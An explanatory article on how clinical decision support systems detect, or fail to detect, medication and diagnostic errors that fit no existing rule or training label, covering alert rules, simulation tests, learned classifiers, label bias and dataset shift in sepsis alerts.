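# Detecting New Kinds of Error in Clinical Decision Systems

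## What counts as a novel error in a clinical decision system?

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that uses a patient's data to advise, warn or check clinicians as they make decisions. Researchers built the first systems in the 1970s, mostly for academic use. Hospitals now run them inside the electronic health record, and the most familiar are the warnings that appear when a doctor orders a drug. By 2013 an estimated 41% of US hospitals with an electronic record also had decision support, as Sutton, Pincock and colleagues (2020) report in *An overview of clinical decision support systems*.

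Most error-detection software looks for kinds of mistake that somebody has already described. An error class is a kind of mistake described well enough for people to write a rule for it or label examples of it. A novel error belongs to no class in the system's rules or training labels. This definition needs further explanation because people call several different things "new", and because the usual measures of a good detector give odd results when the errors are rare and unlisted.

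### One order and the checks on it

Heparin is a drug that slows blood clotting. Too high a dose can cause bleeding and too low a dose leaves the patient at risk of clots, so the dose depends on body weight and staff must test the blood repeatedly. *Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2019), a primer from the US government's patient-safety site, AHRQ PSNet, divides the handling of a drug order like this into four steps. The prescriber chooses the drug, dose, frequency and duration. In a paper-based hospital, a clerk then transcribes the order. A pharmacist checks it for interactions and allergies and releases the drug, and a nurse gives it to the patient.

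Software can check the order at several of these points. When the doctor enters it, the ordering system compares the dose with set limits and checks whether the patient already takes a drug that does the same job or one that would be harmful in combination. At the bedside, the nurse scans a barcode, and the software checks that the drug matches the patient and the prescription. Sutton and colleagues describe hospitals that connect all the steps in a "closed loop". In 2020 they found that adoption of bedside scanning was relatively low, partly because of cost. They also note that staff can skip the technology or work around it.

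Now suppose the doctor has two records open and enters the heparin in the wrong one. The dose is within the limits. The second patient isn't allergic to heparin and takes nothing that interacts with it, so neither the ordering screen nor the pharmacy software raises a warning. The barcode matches at the bedside because the prescription names this patient. Every check has worked as designed, but the patient is about to receive heparin they don't need, and the last safeguard may be a nurse who wonders why it was prescribed.

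Three kinds of software could do this checking. A rule-based system warns when a case meets conditions that people wrote in advance, such as a dose above a limit. Most systems are still rule-based, according to the review *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing*. A narrow learned system is a statistical model that has learned one task from past data, such as predicting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or flagging risky prescriptions. Sutton and colleagues wrote in 2020 that learned systems were not yet widely used. By 2026, a National Academy of Medicine commentary, *Patient Safety in the Era of AI*, listed detecting adverse events and predicting medication errors among current uses of AI, largely within individual health systems. A large language model has learned from a vast body of general text, and can read an order together with the doctor's notes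 and comment on both in prose. It matters to the question of novel errors because it can comment on a particular mistake without anyone first writing a rule or labeling examples for it.

### Errors, near misses and harm

The glossary of the Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000) defines an error as a planned action that does not go as intended, or the use of a wrong plan. AHRQ PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019) adds that an error may be an act of commission (doing the wrong thing) or omission (failing to do the right thing), and that it must lead to a bad outcome or have significant potential to do so. An adverse event is harm, meaning an injury, that comes from medical care rather than from the underlying disease.

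Error and harm only partly overlap. The glossary of the Betsy Lehman Center, a patient-safety agency in Massachusetts, gives the example of a patient with a penicillin allergy who receives penicillin, which is an error, but has no reaction. Harm can also occur without an error. AHRQ PSNet recounts a case in which a patient had a stroke during an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. The doctors had good reason for the examination and performed it in the standard way, so the reviewers recorded an adverse event but found no fault in the care.

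A near miss is an error that does no harm, either because somebody catches it in time or through luck. Organisations disagree on whether an error that reaches the patient can still count as one. AHRQ PSNet gives the example of a nurse who hands a patient his roommate's pills, which he recognises as not his and refuses, and calls it a near miss. *Patient Safety Definitions*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), describes almost the same case but classes it as an incident because the drug had reached the patient. Health.mil's *Patient Safety Event (PS Event)* (2023) makes the same distinction for the US military's health system. Two hospitals that report their near misses may therefore be counting different things. For software that reads orders, the wider definition is more practical, since nobody knows at the time of the check whether the error will reach the patient.

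Some researchers would tie the word "error" more closely to harm. The review *What is an error?* argues for counting only failed processes with a clear link to adverse outcomes, and for spending effort on them in proportion to their effect. This would appeal to anyone who has to answer alerts all day, but it fits novel errors badly. Establishing such a link takes many cases, and a new kind of mistake has few, so a detector using this definition would have to wait until enough patients had been harmed.

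### Three meanings of "new"

The misplaced heparin order is a novel error in the strict sense. It is a clinical mistake that no rule or label covers. The doctor made it, the evidence is in the order and the patient's record, and a better checker might have caught it.

A fault in the decision system itself can be new even when the clinical mistake it causes is familiar. Sutton and colleagues describe an alert intended to ensure that patients received certain vaccines after surgeons removed their spleen, an operation that raises the risk of infection. The alert fired only if the patient's "problem list", a summary page in the record, mentioned the operation. Among patients whose records contained the word "splenectomy", 71% had no such entry, so the alert did not fire for them. Missed vaccination was a familiar mistake, and the hospital had even built a rule to prevent it, but nobody had noticed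 the gap between the rule and the records. The Institute of Medicine calls this type of flaw a latent error, one in design or maintenance that can lie dormant for a long time before it leads someone at the front line to make a mistake.

Third, the patient or disease may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Researchers call this an out-of-distribution case. For example, a prescription checker trained only on data from adults may receive an order for a small child, whose dose must follow body weight. The order may be correct, but the checker's output, whether a warning or silence, is in doubt because the case is new.

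A misplaced order and an alert that reads the wrong page of the record can occur together, and a hospital reviewing an injury may find it hard to distinguish them. They still need different remedies. A pharmacist can correct the order, but handling individual orders carefully will not repair the alert.

Novelty in all three senses is relative to a system. Pharmacists are familiar with wrong-patient orders, and in 2015 the National Quality Forum, a US body that endorses measures of health care quality, endorsed a method for counting them. But these orders are still novel errors for software that checks only doses, duplicates and interactions. Sutton and colleagues found that the algorithms for identifying harmful drug combinations vary widely between systems, so a dangerous pair that is a known error in one hospital's software may be novel in another's.

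What people know also changes. AHRQ PSNet gives the example of bloodstream infections from central lines, which are tubes placed in large veins. After researchers published a set of measures that prevented many of these infections, reviewers may have begun to judge all of them preventable, including some they would once have put down to bad luck. An error that is new to one piece of software can often be caught once someone writes the missing rule, but nobody can yet write that rule for an error that is new to everybody. Success in detecting the first kind is therefore weak evidence of success in detecting the second.

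### What the detection measures mean when errors are rare

A detector's sensitivity is the share of real errors it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct actions it leaves unflagged. Its positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of its alerts that point to real errors. Its alert burden is the number of alerts staff must handle for a given amount of work.

A hypothetical hospital has 100,000 orders, of which 1,000 contain errors. Fifty of these errors fit no known class. The hospital's detector has a sensitivity of 80% for both known and novel errors, and a specificity of 99%.

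| Orders | Number | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 99,000 | 990 | 98,010 |
| Errors of a known class | 950 | 760 | 190 |
| Novel errors | 50 | 40 | 10 |

The detector catches 40 of the 50 novel errors, which sounds impressive. It also raises 990 false alarms, because 1% of 99,000 is a large number next to 50. Leaving aside the alerts on known errors, staff have 1,030 alerts to look into and 40 of them are right:

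PPV = 40 / (40 + 990) ≈ 3.9%, or about one alert in 26.

Higher sensitivity would hardly change this, because even if the detector caught all 50, only about one in 21 alerts would be correct. Reducing false alarms would help far more. A specificity of 99.9% would reduce them to 99, and roughly two in seven alerts would be correct.

The table also shows how easily a good overall score can hide a failure on novel errors. Across all alerts, 800 of 1,790 are correct, a PPV of about 45%. If the detector missed all 50 novel errors, its overall PPV would fall to 43% and its overall sensitivity would fall from 80% to 76%. A hospital that tracked only those totals might attribute the drop to chance.

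An error rate of 1% is on the low side. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry*, a review of earlier studies, cites prescribing error rates of 8.9% in England and 7.5% in Scotland, and older American figures from 0.4% to 15.4%. The figure of 50 novel errors is pure assumption, but wrong-patient orders, which ordinary drug checks can miss, have a similar frequency. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) reports 11,537 apparent wrong-patient orders among 21.4 million orders in one large American health system in 2018, or about 54 in every 100,000.

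At that system's volume, a specificity of 99% would produce about 580 false alarms a day. Sutton and colleagues report that clinicians who receive too many insignificant alerts tend to start dismissing alerts regardless of importance, a reaction known as alert fatigue.

Published results for learned systems often come from settings where the event being predicted is much more common. *Better medicine through machine learning* (Saria, Butte and Sheikh, 2018) describes a model called Pythia that predicted complications after surgery with a sensitivity of 0.75 and a PPV of 0.35, so about one in three flagged patients had a complication. But complications followed 16% of the operations, and the novel errors in the example above are about 320 times rarer, so the PPV does not carry over to that example.

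### Nobody has the full list

PPV is easier to check than sensitivity, because staff can investigate each alert and count the ones that point to real errors. Measuring sensitivity requires counting the errors the detector missed, which takes a complete list of errors from another source. Hospitals can at least search their records for the pattern of a known class of error, but they can't do this for a novel error because they don't have a pattern to search for.

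Incident reports are a poor substitute. People can report an error only if they know it has occurred, as the systematic review *Drug Administration Errors in Hospital Inpatients* points out. Many events go unrecorded even when patients are harmed. For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) identified harm events among Medicare patients discharged in October 2018. Investigators then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had recorded these events. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 49% of the events were missing, it was unclear whether another 16% had been recorded, and staff had not thought of 46% of the missed events as harm.

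An earlier HHS OIG report, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, found that incident reporting alone captured only 14% of harm. The later report also included other forms of surveillance, so the two figures don't show that detection improved. Both reports concern harm, and errors that hurt nobody presumably leave even fewer records.

Direct observation finds far more errors than voluntary reporting. *Beyond Human Error*, a review of medication safety in intensive care, cites 0.95 medication errors per patient per day when observers watched and as few as 0.02 from voluntary reports. But observers also look for predefined kinds of error. They usually follow a nurse, note each dose and compare their notes with the prescription, so they would record no error if the nurse gave the misplaced heparin as prescribed. Reviewers who read whole patient charts could notice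 that the drug made no sense for this patient, but AHRQ PSNet reports that even highly trained reviewers usually reach only moderate agreement on whether an adverse event took place.

Spector and colleagues use a cleverer source, the log of what clinicians do on screen. Their wrong-patient measure flags an order that a clinician places, cancels within 10 minutes and then enters for a different patient within the next 10 minutes. Researchers phone the clinicians soon afterwards to ask whether it was a mistake, and *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, a study that used the measure, gives its PPV as about 76%. This is again a PPV, so it doesn't measure how many errors the method misses. The method finds only errors that clinicians noticed and corrected themselves, so it misses the heparin order that nobody noticed.

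In 81,506 cases, a drug order was cancelled and then placed again for the same patient with some detail changed. About half of these corrected orders fell outside the five listed types of change, such as dose or route, and were classed as other or unknown.

A hospital can also plant invented errors in test records and count how many the detector finds. Because the number of planted errors is known, the hospital can calculate the detector's sensitivity, and the test is a fair one for errors that are new to the software. But someone has to think of each planted error, so the test does not show how well the detector would find errors that no one has thought of yet.

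## What happens when an error fits none of the rules?

The system warns about a planted error only if one of its rules describes that error. Most prescribing rules have the same four parts: an event that triggers the check, the data the rule uses, a condition, and a message. A fairly simple rule from India shows how these parts work together and how little of the patient's situation they may cover.

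### The parts of a rule

HealthPlix, which runs India's largest electronic record platform for doctors, built a warning for harmful drug combinations. Shao, Choudhary and Majumdar (2026) describe and test the warning in *Reducing Prescription Errors Through Information Intervention*. Majumdar works for HealthPlix.

When a doctor adds a drug to a prescription, the rule checks the active ingredients of every drug on that prescription against the company's database of major interactions, which are combinations that may threaten the patient's life. If two ingredients are listed as a pair, the first drug turns light red, a warning sign appears next to the second, and a message at the bottom of the screen names the two ingredients. The doctor can continue without responding.

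One such pair is spironolactone, which makes the body shed fluid, and telmisartan, which lowers blood pressure. Both can raise potassium in the blood, and too much potassium can stop the heart. A doctor who prescribes the two together sees the warning.

Now suppose the doctor prescribes only spironolactone, for a patient whose last blood test showed a dangerously high potassium level. The danger is the same as before. The platform has a panel for test results on the same screen, but this rule checks only for pairs of ingredients, and there is no second drug, so nothing turns red.

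### What a blank screen means

The doctor sees what they would see for a patient with normal potassium. A rule like this either shows a warning or shows nothing, and a missing warning can have several causes. The check may have run and found no match, there may be no rule for this danger, the rule may lack the data it needs, or the hospital may have switched it off. The screen doesn't show which cause applies, and a busy doctor can easily take the missing warning as approval.

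Staff often have no document that explains what the alerts cover. Omoto, Inagaki and colleagues surveyed 41 hospitals in one Japanese prefecture for *Implementation of medication alert systems and pharmacist satisfaction* (2026). Of the 35 that showed prescribing alerts to doctors, only eight had a manual that clearly specified what the alerts covered. Eighteen had a check for drugs that a patient's disease rules out, but six of those had disabled it.

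The pharmacy is supposed to provide a second check, but its software often checked less. Of 33 hospitals with alerts for pharmacists, 12 had an allergy check in the pharmacy system and only seven had it switched on. A pharmacist in one of the other 26 might see no warning and assume that the software had checked the drug against the patient's allergies. The survey did not measure how often this happens. Most of the hospitals did run an allergy check when the doctor entered the order, which gave patients some protection, but the lack of a pharmacy warning did not mean that a second check had taken place.

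Omoto and colleagues recommend that hospitals tell staff which checks run at each step. A screen could also show that the system had checked for interactions but not for kidney function. This would help only with dangers that somebody has thought of but left out of the checks.

### What rules achieve on listed errors

Rules work on the errors they describe. *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts* (Ojeleye, Avery and colleagues, 2013) reviewed five American studies of alerts in pharmacy software, and all five found fewer errors or less harm. In one randomised trial, pharmacists received alerts about drugs that patients with weak kidneys should avoid or take in smaller doses. The share of inappropriate prescriptions was 33% with the alerts and 49% without. In another, 2.9% of pregnant women in the group with alerts received a drug that could harm the fetus, compared with 5.5%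 in the control group. That trial's software would not print the label until the pharmacist had intervened, so the warning was hard to ignore.

A teaching hospital in the same review had a rule for the potassium problem described above. The software showed the pharmacist the patient's last potassium result if it was above a set value. The number of patients who needed treatment for high potassium fell from 48 before the alert to 14 afterwards. The study had no control group, so other changes at the hospital may explain part of the fall.

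Rules can also outperform people on a narrow task. *Validity of a clinical decision rule based alert system* (2013) compared a kidney-dosing rule with the routine work of hospital pharmacists on 5,006 prescription lines. A senior pharmacist who reviewed both counted 143 mistakes by the software and 261 by the pharmacists. The two agreed very little on which doses were wrong (0.106, where 1 is perfect agreement), which suggests that a hospital gains from having both. Pharmacists also had no time to check about a quarter of the lines, a limit that doesn't apply to the software.

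In the much larger HealthPlix experiment, Shao and colleagues randomly assigned 1,701 doctors, all working alone in their clinics. On 30 June 2022 the company switched on the warning for 473 of them and left the other 1,228 with the old screen for a month. Before the experiment, doctors in the first group prescribed an average of 2.16 listed interactions a day. The warning reduced this by 0.186 a day, or 8.6%, relative to the control group.

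Amar Ujala's *अब चिकित्सकों की लिखी दवाओं में गलती पकड़ रहा एआई*, a Hindi news report, credited this result to an AI that had corrected 2.8 million prescriptions and helped the busiest doctors most. The paper describes a system that looks things up in a list, and it reports no significant difference by workload. The 2.8 million prescriptions are the entire dataset, including the control group and almost three months of prescriptions from before the warning began. By a rough estimate from the paper's totals, doctors wrote about 200,000 of them with the warning switched on.

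The study counted every listed drug pair as an error, even if a doctor had good reason to prescribe it. It did not measure harm to patients. Its closest measure was how many patients returned within seven days, which did not change significantly. The paper's estimates of 134 lives and US$4.8 million saved per year are extrapolated from the fall in listed pairs. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a systematic review of such software, starts from the premise that its effect on patients is unproven.

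Shao and colleagues also report a fall of 0.032 a day in "new errors", but these were new only to the doctor. A pair counted as new if that doctor had not prescribed it since data collection began in April, and it was on the company's list all along. They take the fall as evidence that doctors learned something general about interactions. The evidence is weak because they compared only the prescriptions that doctors had not corrected after a warning with all prescriptions in the control group. Leaving out the corrected prescriptions removes many that originally contained an interaction, but only from the group with warnings, so that group would look better even if nobody had learned anything. The overall fall in errors in the uncorrected prescriptions did take a few days to appear, which fits with learning.

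Nobody counted harmful combinations that were missing from the list. So even if the doctors did learn, the experiment can't show whether those who had seen many warnings became more alert to these combinations or started to rely on the red highlighting.

### Tests with invented patients

U.S. hospitals can try invented errors on their own software using a standard test from the Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit that represents employers and other buyers of health care. Nearly 3,000 hospitals took the test in 2024, according to *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026).

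Each hospital receives 10 to 14 fictitious patients, complete with age, weight, allergies, diagnoses and laboratory results, and enters them in its working record system. A prescriber then enters a set of test orders for them and writes down any advice that appears. The score is a simple fraction:

score = test orders that drew a correct alert / test orders that the prescriber could enter

Hospitals get slightly different sets of test orders, so they can't prepare for particular ones. To meet the standard in the Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026), a system must alert prescribers to at least 60% of common, serious prescribing errors. Healthcare Innovation reported in *CPOE Systems Failed to Flag 13 Percent of Potentially Fatal Medication Orders* that the systems tested in 2015 missed 39% of potentially harmful orders and 13% of potentially fatal ones. Co and colleagues put recent overall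 scores at about 75%.

The overall score hides large differences between kinds of error. The table combines two sets of somewhat older results. Co and colleagues tested Medi-Span, a commercial collection of drug rules, with every alert switched on, before any hospital had adapted it, and compared the results with the 2018 average for hospitals using it. Two of the five authors work for the company that sells Medi-Span. Classen, Longhurst and colleagues (2023), in *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance*, give averages for 112 hospitals in 2017 and 2018, whatever product they used.

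| What the order conflicts with | Medi-Span, all alerts on | Hospitals using Medi-Span | Hospitals in Classen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 100% | 96.6% | 98.1% |
| Route, such as mouth or vein | 50% | 95.3% | 94.0% |
| Limit for a single dose | 100% | 80.6% | 88.2% |
| Limit for a daily dose | 100% | 80.4% | 87.7% |
| Another drug | 100% | 78.0% | 77.5% |
| A drug that does the same job | 100% | 75.0% | 70.4% |
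| Laboratory result | not tested | left out | 52.4% |
| Diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% | 32.4% |
| Need for monitoring | not tested | left out | 32.6% |
| Age | 100% | 22.0% | 31.4% |
| Overall | 94% | 65.7% | 67.3% |

Hospitals did well on allergy and route checks but badly on checks that depend on the patient's condition. Missing data explains only part of this difference. Every hospital record contains the patient's age, and Medi-Span caught all the age errors when its alerts were on. Yet the hospitals using it caught only about one in five. Overall scores among hospitals using Medi-Span ranged from 24.2% to 100%. Co and colleagues found that the brand of record system accounted for only about 0.1% of the variation in scores, and they attribute most of the differences to the settings each hospital chose.

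English hospitals have a similar simulation test, ePRaSE, and much the same need for it. *Are electronic prescribing systems as safe as we think?* (Bone, 2026) cites an estimate that medication errors cause 712 deaths a year in England and contribute to 1,708 more, although electronic prescribing is now well established in hospitals there.

A high score on the Leapfrog Group's test is little evidence that a system can detect new kinds of error, because the group describes its test orders as "frequent serious medication errors known to cause harm". A hospital could score 100% and its system could still give no warning when a doctor orders heparin in the wrong patient's record. The group explained in its notes for 2025 that alerts about excessive doses and wrong routes need not depend on the patient and may appear whenever anyone orders the drug.

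### Why more rules don't close the gap

The teaching hospital responded to the spironolactone order by adding a rule about potassium, but the rule needs a recent blood test. If another clinic did the test and the result never reached the hospital's system, no warning appears. Pharmacists in the Japanese survey described the same problem with other data. In some hospitals, the pharmacy system did not receive diagnoses or allergies from the main record, so somebody had to retype them. Some systems also failed to compare new prescriptions with medicines that patients had brought from home.

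There are also far too many possible combinations. A prescription for 12 drugs contains 66 pairs. A hospital that stocks 1,000 drugs has 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible groups of three, before anyone considers age, kidney function or diagnosis. The great majority are harmless or will never occur, but people can write rules only for the harmful ones they know about. (Software can also flag an order simply because it is unusual, but such a check works differently and has problems of its own.)

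Hand-written rules need constant maintenance. The Leapfrog Group has updated its test orders to keep up with clinical guidelines, and hospitals have to do the same with their live rules. Some of those rules may stop working without anyone noticing. Maintenance can also reduce false alerts. In the kidney trial that Ojeleye and colleagues reviewed, 32% of alerts were false at first because the software applied an unsuitable cut-off for kidney function. A year after the team gave each drug its own cut-off, only 0.5% were false. The researchers in the pregnancy trial, however, stopped early because of false alerts.

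Exceptions are harder to maintain than cut-offs. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Clinical decision support tools in pharmacy practice* describes a child whose kidney disorder made them constantly lose potassium in their urine. Specialists had prescribed a large potassium supplement to replace it. The prescription was correct, but the software raised a high-severity alert because the daily dose and frequency exceeded the standard limits. The hospital could exempt children with this disorder, but the software would then not warn of a real overdose in one of them unless somebody also worked out a special limit, which may need to change as the disease does.

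Clinicians respond to alerts like this one by overriding them, continuing with the order despite the warning. At a roundtable published by BMJ Health and Care Informatics (2022), the patient-safety researcher David Bates said that staff at his institution overrode about 98% of medication alerts. He also mentioned a study in which doctors overrode all 5,095 suggestions they received. Both rates are slightly above the range of 46.2% to 96.2% found in a recent systematic review that Omoto and colleagues cite.

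Overriding an alert can be the right decision, as it would have been for the doctor who overrode the child's potassium alert, and a high override rate may only show that a hospital's rules are poor. But overriding may become a habit. Shao and colleagues cite earlier research in which clinicians who had overridden an alert once did so again about 99% of the time. Another study they cite found that the override rate rose by 1% for every 100 additional alerts. So adding a rule for a rare error also adds to alert fatigue.

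Hospitals switch off the checks that annoy people most, which probably explains many of the low scores in the table. HealthPlix tried a warning that never interrupts the doctor. Doctors later praised it, but they still prescribed an average of 1.98 listed drug interactions a day while it was on.

### Errors that the software created

Order-entry software removed some old mistakes, such as those caused by illegible handwriting, but it also produces mistakes of its own. In 2005 Koppel and colleagues described 22 types of error risk that a widely used system made worse at an American teaching hospital. One came from the list of doses on the ordering screen. The list reflected the tablet sizes that the pharmacy stocked, but some junior doctors took it as a guide to the usual dose. If the pharmacy stocked a drug in 10 mg units and patients normally needed 20 or 30 mg, a doctor might order only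 10 mg.

No one had planned for this mistake, since it could hardly have occurred before the screen existed. A maximum-dose rule would not have caught it because the dose was too low. Koppel's team found such problems by interviewing staff and watching them work.

Newer systems have similar problems. A participant in the roundtable published by BMJ Health and Care Informatics agreed that computers had made prescribing safer, but pointed to errors when clinicians choose from drop-down menus. A doctor who clicks one line too low may order the wrong drug at a normal dose for that drug. To detect this error, software would have to compare the drug with the reason for prescribing it. Checking whether a diagnosis rules out a drug is easier, yet hospitals in the Leapfrog test caught only about a third of the orders with that problem.

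## What does a narrow learned system do with a case it was never trained on?

A narrow learned system can compare a drug with the patient's diagnosis without a rule for every pairing, provided it can learn from past cases which combinations led to trouble. Its main advantage over rules is that it can generalise from known errors to variants of them. A rule that warns about potassium above 5.5 millimoles per litre does nothing at 5.4, but a model trained on many similar orders can give a high risk score to a patient at 5.4 who is also old and has failing kidneys.

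The model's possible answers are fixed during training, however. A case that fits none of them still gets one.

### A fixed list of answers

Imagine a model that sorts breathless patients into three classes: pneumonia, heart failure and asthma. For each patient it first calculates a score for each class, which can be any number. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a class = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all listed classes

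Here e is a constant, about 2.718. If the scores are 6 for pneumonia, 1 for heart failure and 0 for asthma, the three powers of e are about 403.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 407.1. Pneumonia gets 403.4 / 407.1, or 99%. Heart failure gets 0.7% and asthma 0.2%.

This patient actually has a blood clot in the lung, which can resemble pneumonia. Doctors treat these clots with drugs such as heparin. The model has no class for clots, so the sum has no term for them. The three probabilities must add up to 100% whatever is wrong with the patient.

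The 99% also does not show how well pneumonia fits the case. Subtracting 10 from every score gives −4, −9 and −10, and the formula still returns 99% for pneumonia, because only the differences between the scores affect the result. A doctor who reads "99% pneumonia" learns that pneumonia scored far higher than two alternatives.

Many medical models instead give each disease its own yes-or-no probability, since a patient can have several diseases at once. Such a model can answer no to everything, but this may be worse for a patient with an unlisted disease, because a row of low probabilities suggests that the patient is healthy. Shi, Malhi and colleagues (2021), in *CheXseen*, tested this with 224,316 chest X-rays. They trained models to recognise three diseases and "no disease", and withheld the labels for six other diseases, including fractures and collapsed lungs. When one of the six appeared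 alone, the models tended to report "no disease". When it appeared alongside a listed disease, they could still recognise the image as abnormal, which might lead a radiologist to look.

One model in the experiment was trained without any images of the six unlisted diseases. Another was trained on those images, labeled only as not normal. The second model was better at telling X-rays that showed only an unlisted disease from normal ones, with an AUC higher by 0.028. (AUC is the probability that a model scores a random case with the condition above a random case without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.) The gap is small, and the test covered only six diseases from a single dataset. Still, the result suggests that a model can learn to detect that something is wrong without learning which disease it is, provided the training data contain examples.

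### Learning from pharmacists' corrections

Most learned detectors of medication errors output only "error" or "no error", according to *Machine learning for medication error detection* (Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues, 2026), a preprint review of 22 studies. An "error" output could in principle cover a kind of mistake that nobody has named, but whether it does so depends largely on where the labels come from.

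Lumio Medication, a system from Lumio Medical, combines a binary classifier with hand-written rules. Corny, Rajkumar and colleagues (2020), in *A machine learning–based clinical decision support system to identify prescriptions*, tested it at a single hospital. They developed the model to identify patients who probably had at least one drug error among their orders, using 133,179 prescription orders for 10,716 patients and information about each patient. On separate data, the combined system caught 74% of the orders that needed a pharmacist's intervention.

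Jercich reports in *Machine learning-based CDS can accurately intercept Rx errors, study finds* that the researchers said none of the missed orders was life-threatening. They also found that the system raised fewer false alerts than conventional software without overlooking patients with errors. But the study left out intensive care and newborn patients, whose units used different software. The 74% figure is also for the rules and the model combined, so it doesn't measure how much the model added.

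A more recent Korean system allows a partial answer. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (Jeong, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for drugs that prevent blood clots, including several forms of heparin. It has 44 rules about the patient and 1,129 about drug interactions. If a rule flags an order, the system sets the risk to 1. Otherwise it uses a machine-learning model's estimate of the probability that a pharmacist would need to intervene.

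The team trained the model on 75,200 prescriptions from one hospital, where pharmacists review every order and record why they step in. The pharmacists had recorded an error in 812 of these prescriptions, or 1.1%. To test the finished system, at least two pharmacists independently reviewed every relevant prescription over short periods at three hospitals.

| Hospital | Prescriptions | Needed intervention | Alerts | Alerts from the model alone |
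|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (where the team built the system) | 466 | 12 | 88 | 21 |
| B | 966 | 82 | 310 | 111 |
| C, first test | 417 | 22 | 117 | 9 |
| C, second test | 31 | 4 | 7 | 0 |

The system flagged all 120 prescriptions that needed intervention and 402 that didn't, so about 23% of its alerts were correct. Jeong and colleagues warn that the tests lasted only one to five days each and that an order could trigger an alert in two ways, which makes misses less likely.

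The model alone raised 141 of the 522 alerts, for orders that broke none of the 1,173 rules. According to Jeong and colleagues, it can flag borderline doses and other ambiguous situations that are hard to express as rules. But they don't report in their main results how many of the 141 led to an intervention, so the model's contribution to the perfect score is unclear. Hospital B probably had so many of these alerts because more of its laboratory results were missing. Some may have been useful reminders to test the patient's blood, but a model can also raise alerts for missing data simply because one hospital keeps its records differently from another.

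### Errors that pharmacists never noticed

A model trained on pharmacists' interventions learns to predict interventions. If pharmacists never step in over a correct order, the quantity it estimates for a given kind of order is:

chance of an intervention = chance of an error × chance that a pharmacist notices it

Suppose 4% of such orders contain an error and pharmacists notice three-quarters of the errors. A well-trained model will estimate the risk at 3%, close to the true 4%. If pharmacists never notice the errors, every order enters the training data labeled "no error", and the better the model learns, the closer its estimate comes to zero. More records of the same sort would only make the model more confident in that estimate.

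A model can still help with errors that pharmacists sometimes miss when they are tired or rushed, because it learns from the ones they caught and can flag similar orders. It may also flag an unrecognised error by luck, for example because the patient has weak kidneys and pharmacists often intervene for such patients. Neither effect would help much with the heparin order in the wrong patient's record if pharmacists had always let such orders through.

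The Korean figures give only a rough idea of how many errors go unnoticed. At hospital A, routine review recorded errors in 1.1% of prescriptions in 2020. When pharmacists examined every prescription on two days in 2024, they found errors in 2.6%. Prescribing may have changed in between, and the 2024 figure is based on only 12 errors. Jeong and colleagues accept that interventions may understate the true error rate because pharmacists miss some errors or don't record them. Even the careful review could find only what a pharmacist would recognise as a mistake, so the perfect score is no evidence about errors a pharmacist wouldn't recognise.

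Labels from routine work have other faults. Hêche and colleagues describe a model trained to predict which orders staff would later void, although only about 70% of voided orders were real errors. Hospitals also differ in what they treat as worth correcting. Johns, Guendouz and colleagues (2025) report that pharmacists at the University Hospital of Strasbourg intervened on 12.7% of prescription lines. That is more than 11 times the rate in the Korean training data, though the Korean team counted only certain kinds of intervention for one group of drugs. A model trained at one such hospital and used at another applies the first one's standards. More than half of the studies in Hêche and colleagues' review used data from a single centre, and few tested their model at another.

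The Strasbourg study had far more data than most, with 2,059,847 prescription lines and 260,611 interventions. Its better model found only 46% of the lines that needed an intervention. The reported PPV was 80%, but Johns and colleagues note that their results come from test data with extra copies of the lines needing intervention. The published figures are consistent if those lines made up about 22% of the test data. At the hospital's real rate of 12.7%, the PPV would be closer to 70%.

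The choice of inputs may explain some of the misses. The model used the patient's age, sex, ward and test results, and the drug and its route, but not the dose or the diagnosis. Two orders that differed only in dose therefore had identical inputs, even if one dose was ten times too large. The labels included pharmacists' dose corrections, but the model could not connect them with the doses themselves.

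### Sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic

New cases can also arise because the world changes after a model is trained. In early 2020, many American hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model, a learned system already in use before COVID-19 appeared, to warn staff when an inpatient might be developing sepsis.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the number of alerts from a sepsis model before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case, counting at most one alert per patient per day.

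| Time | Inpatients | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Part of the rise in the last column came from hospitals cancelling planned operations, which left them with fewer of the healthier patients. But even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts would have come to only 14% of the patients who remained. Three weeks into the pandemic, staff were also handling 410 more alerts a day, from fewer patients.

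Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Wong and colleagues describe no other response. The pause stopped the false alarms and any correct warnings the model would have given.

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a letter in the New England Journal of Medicine, attributes the problem to distribution shift, a change that leaves the training data unrepresentative of current patients. Before the pandemic, a fever in hospital was a useful sign of bacterial sepsis. Once the wards filled with COVID-19 patients, a fever often had another cause, but the model still treated it as a sign of bacterial sepsis.

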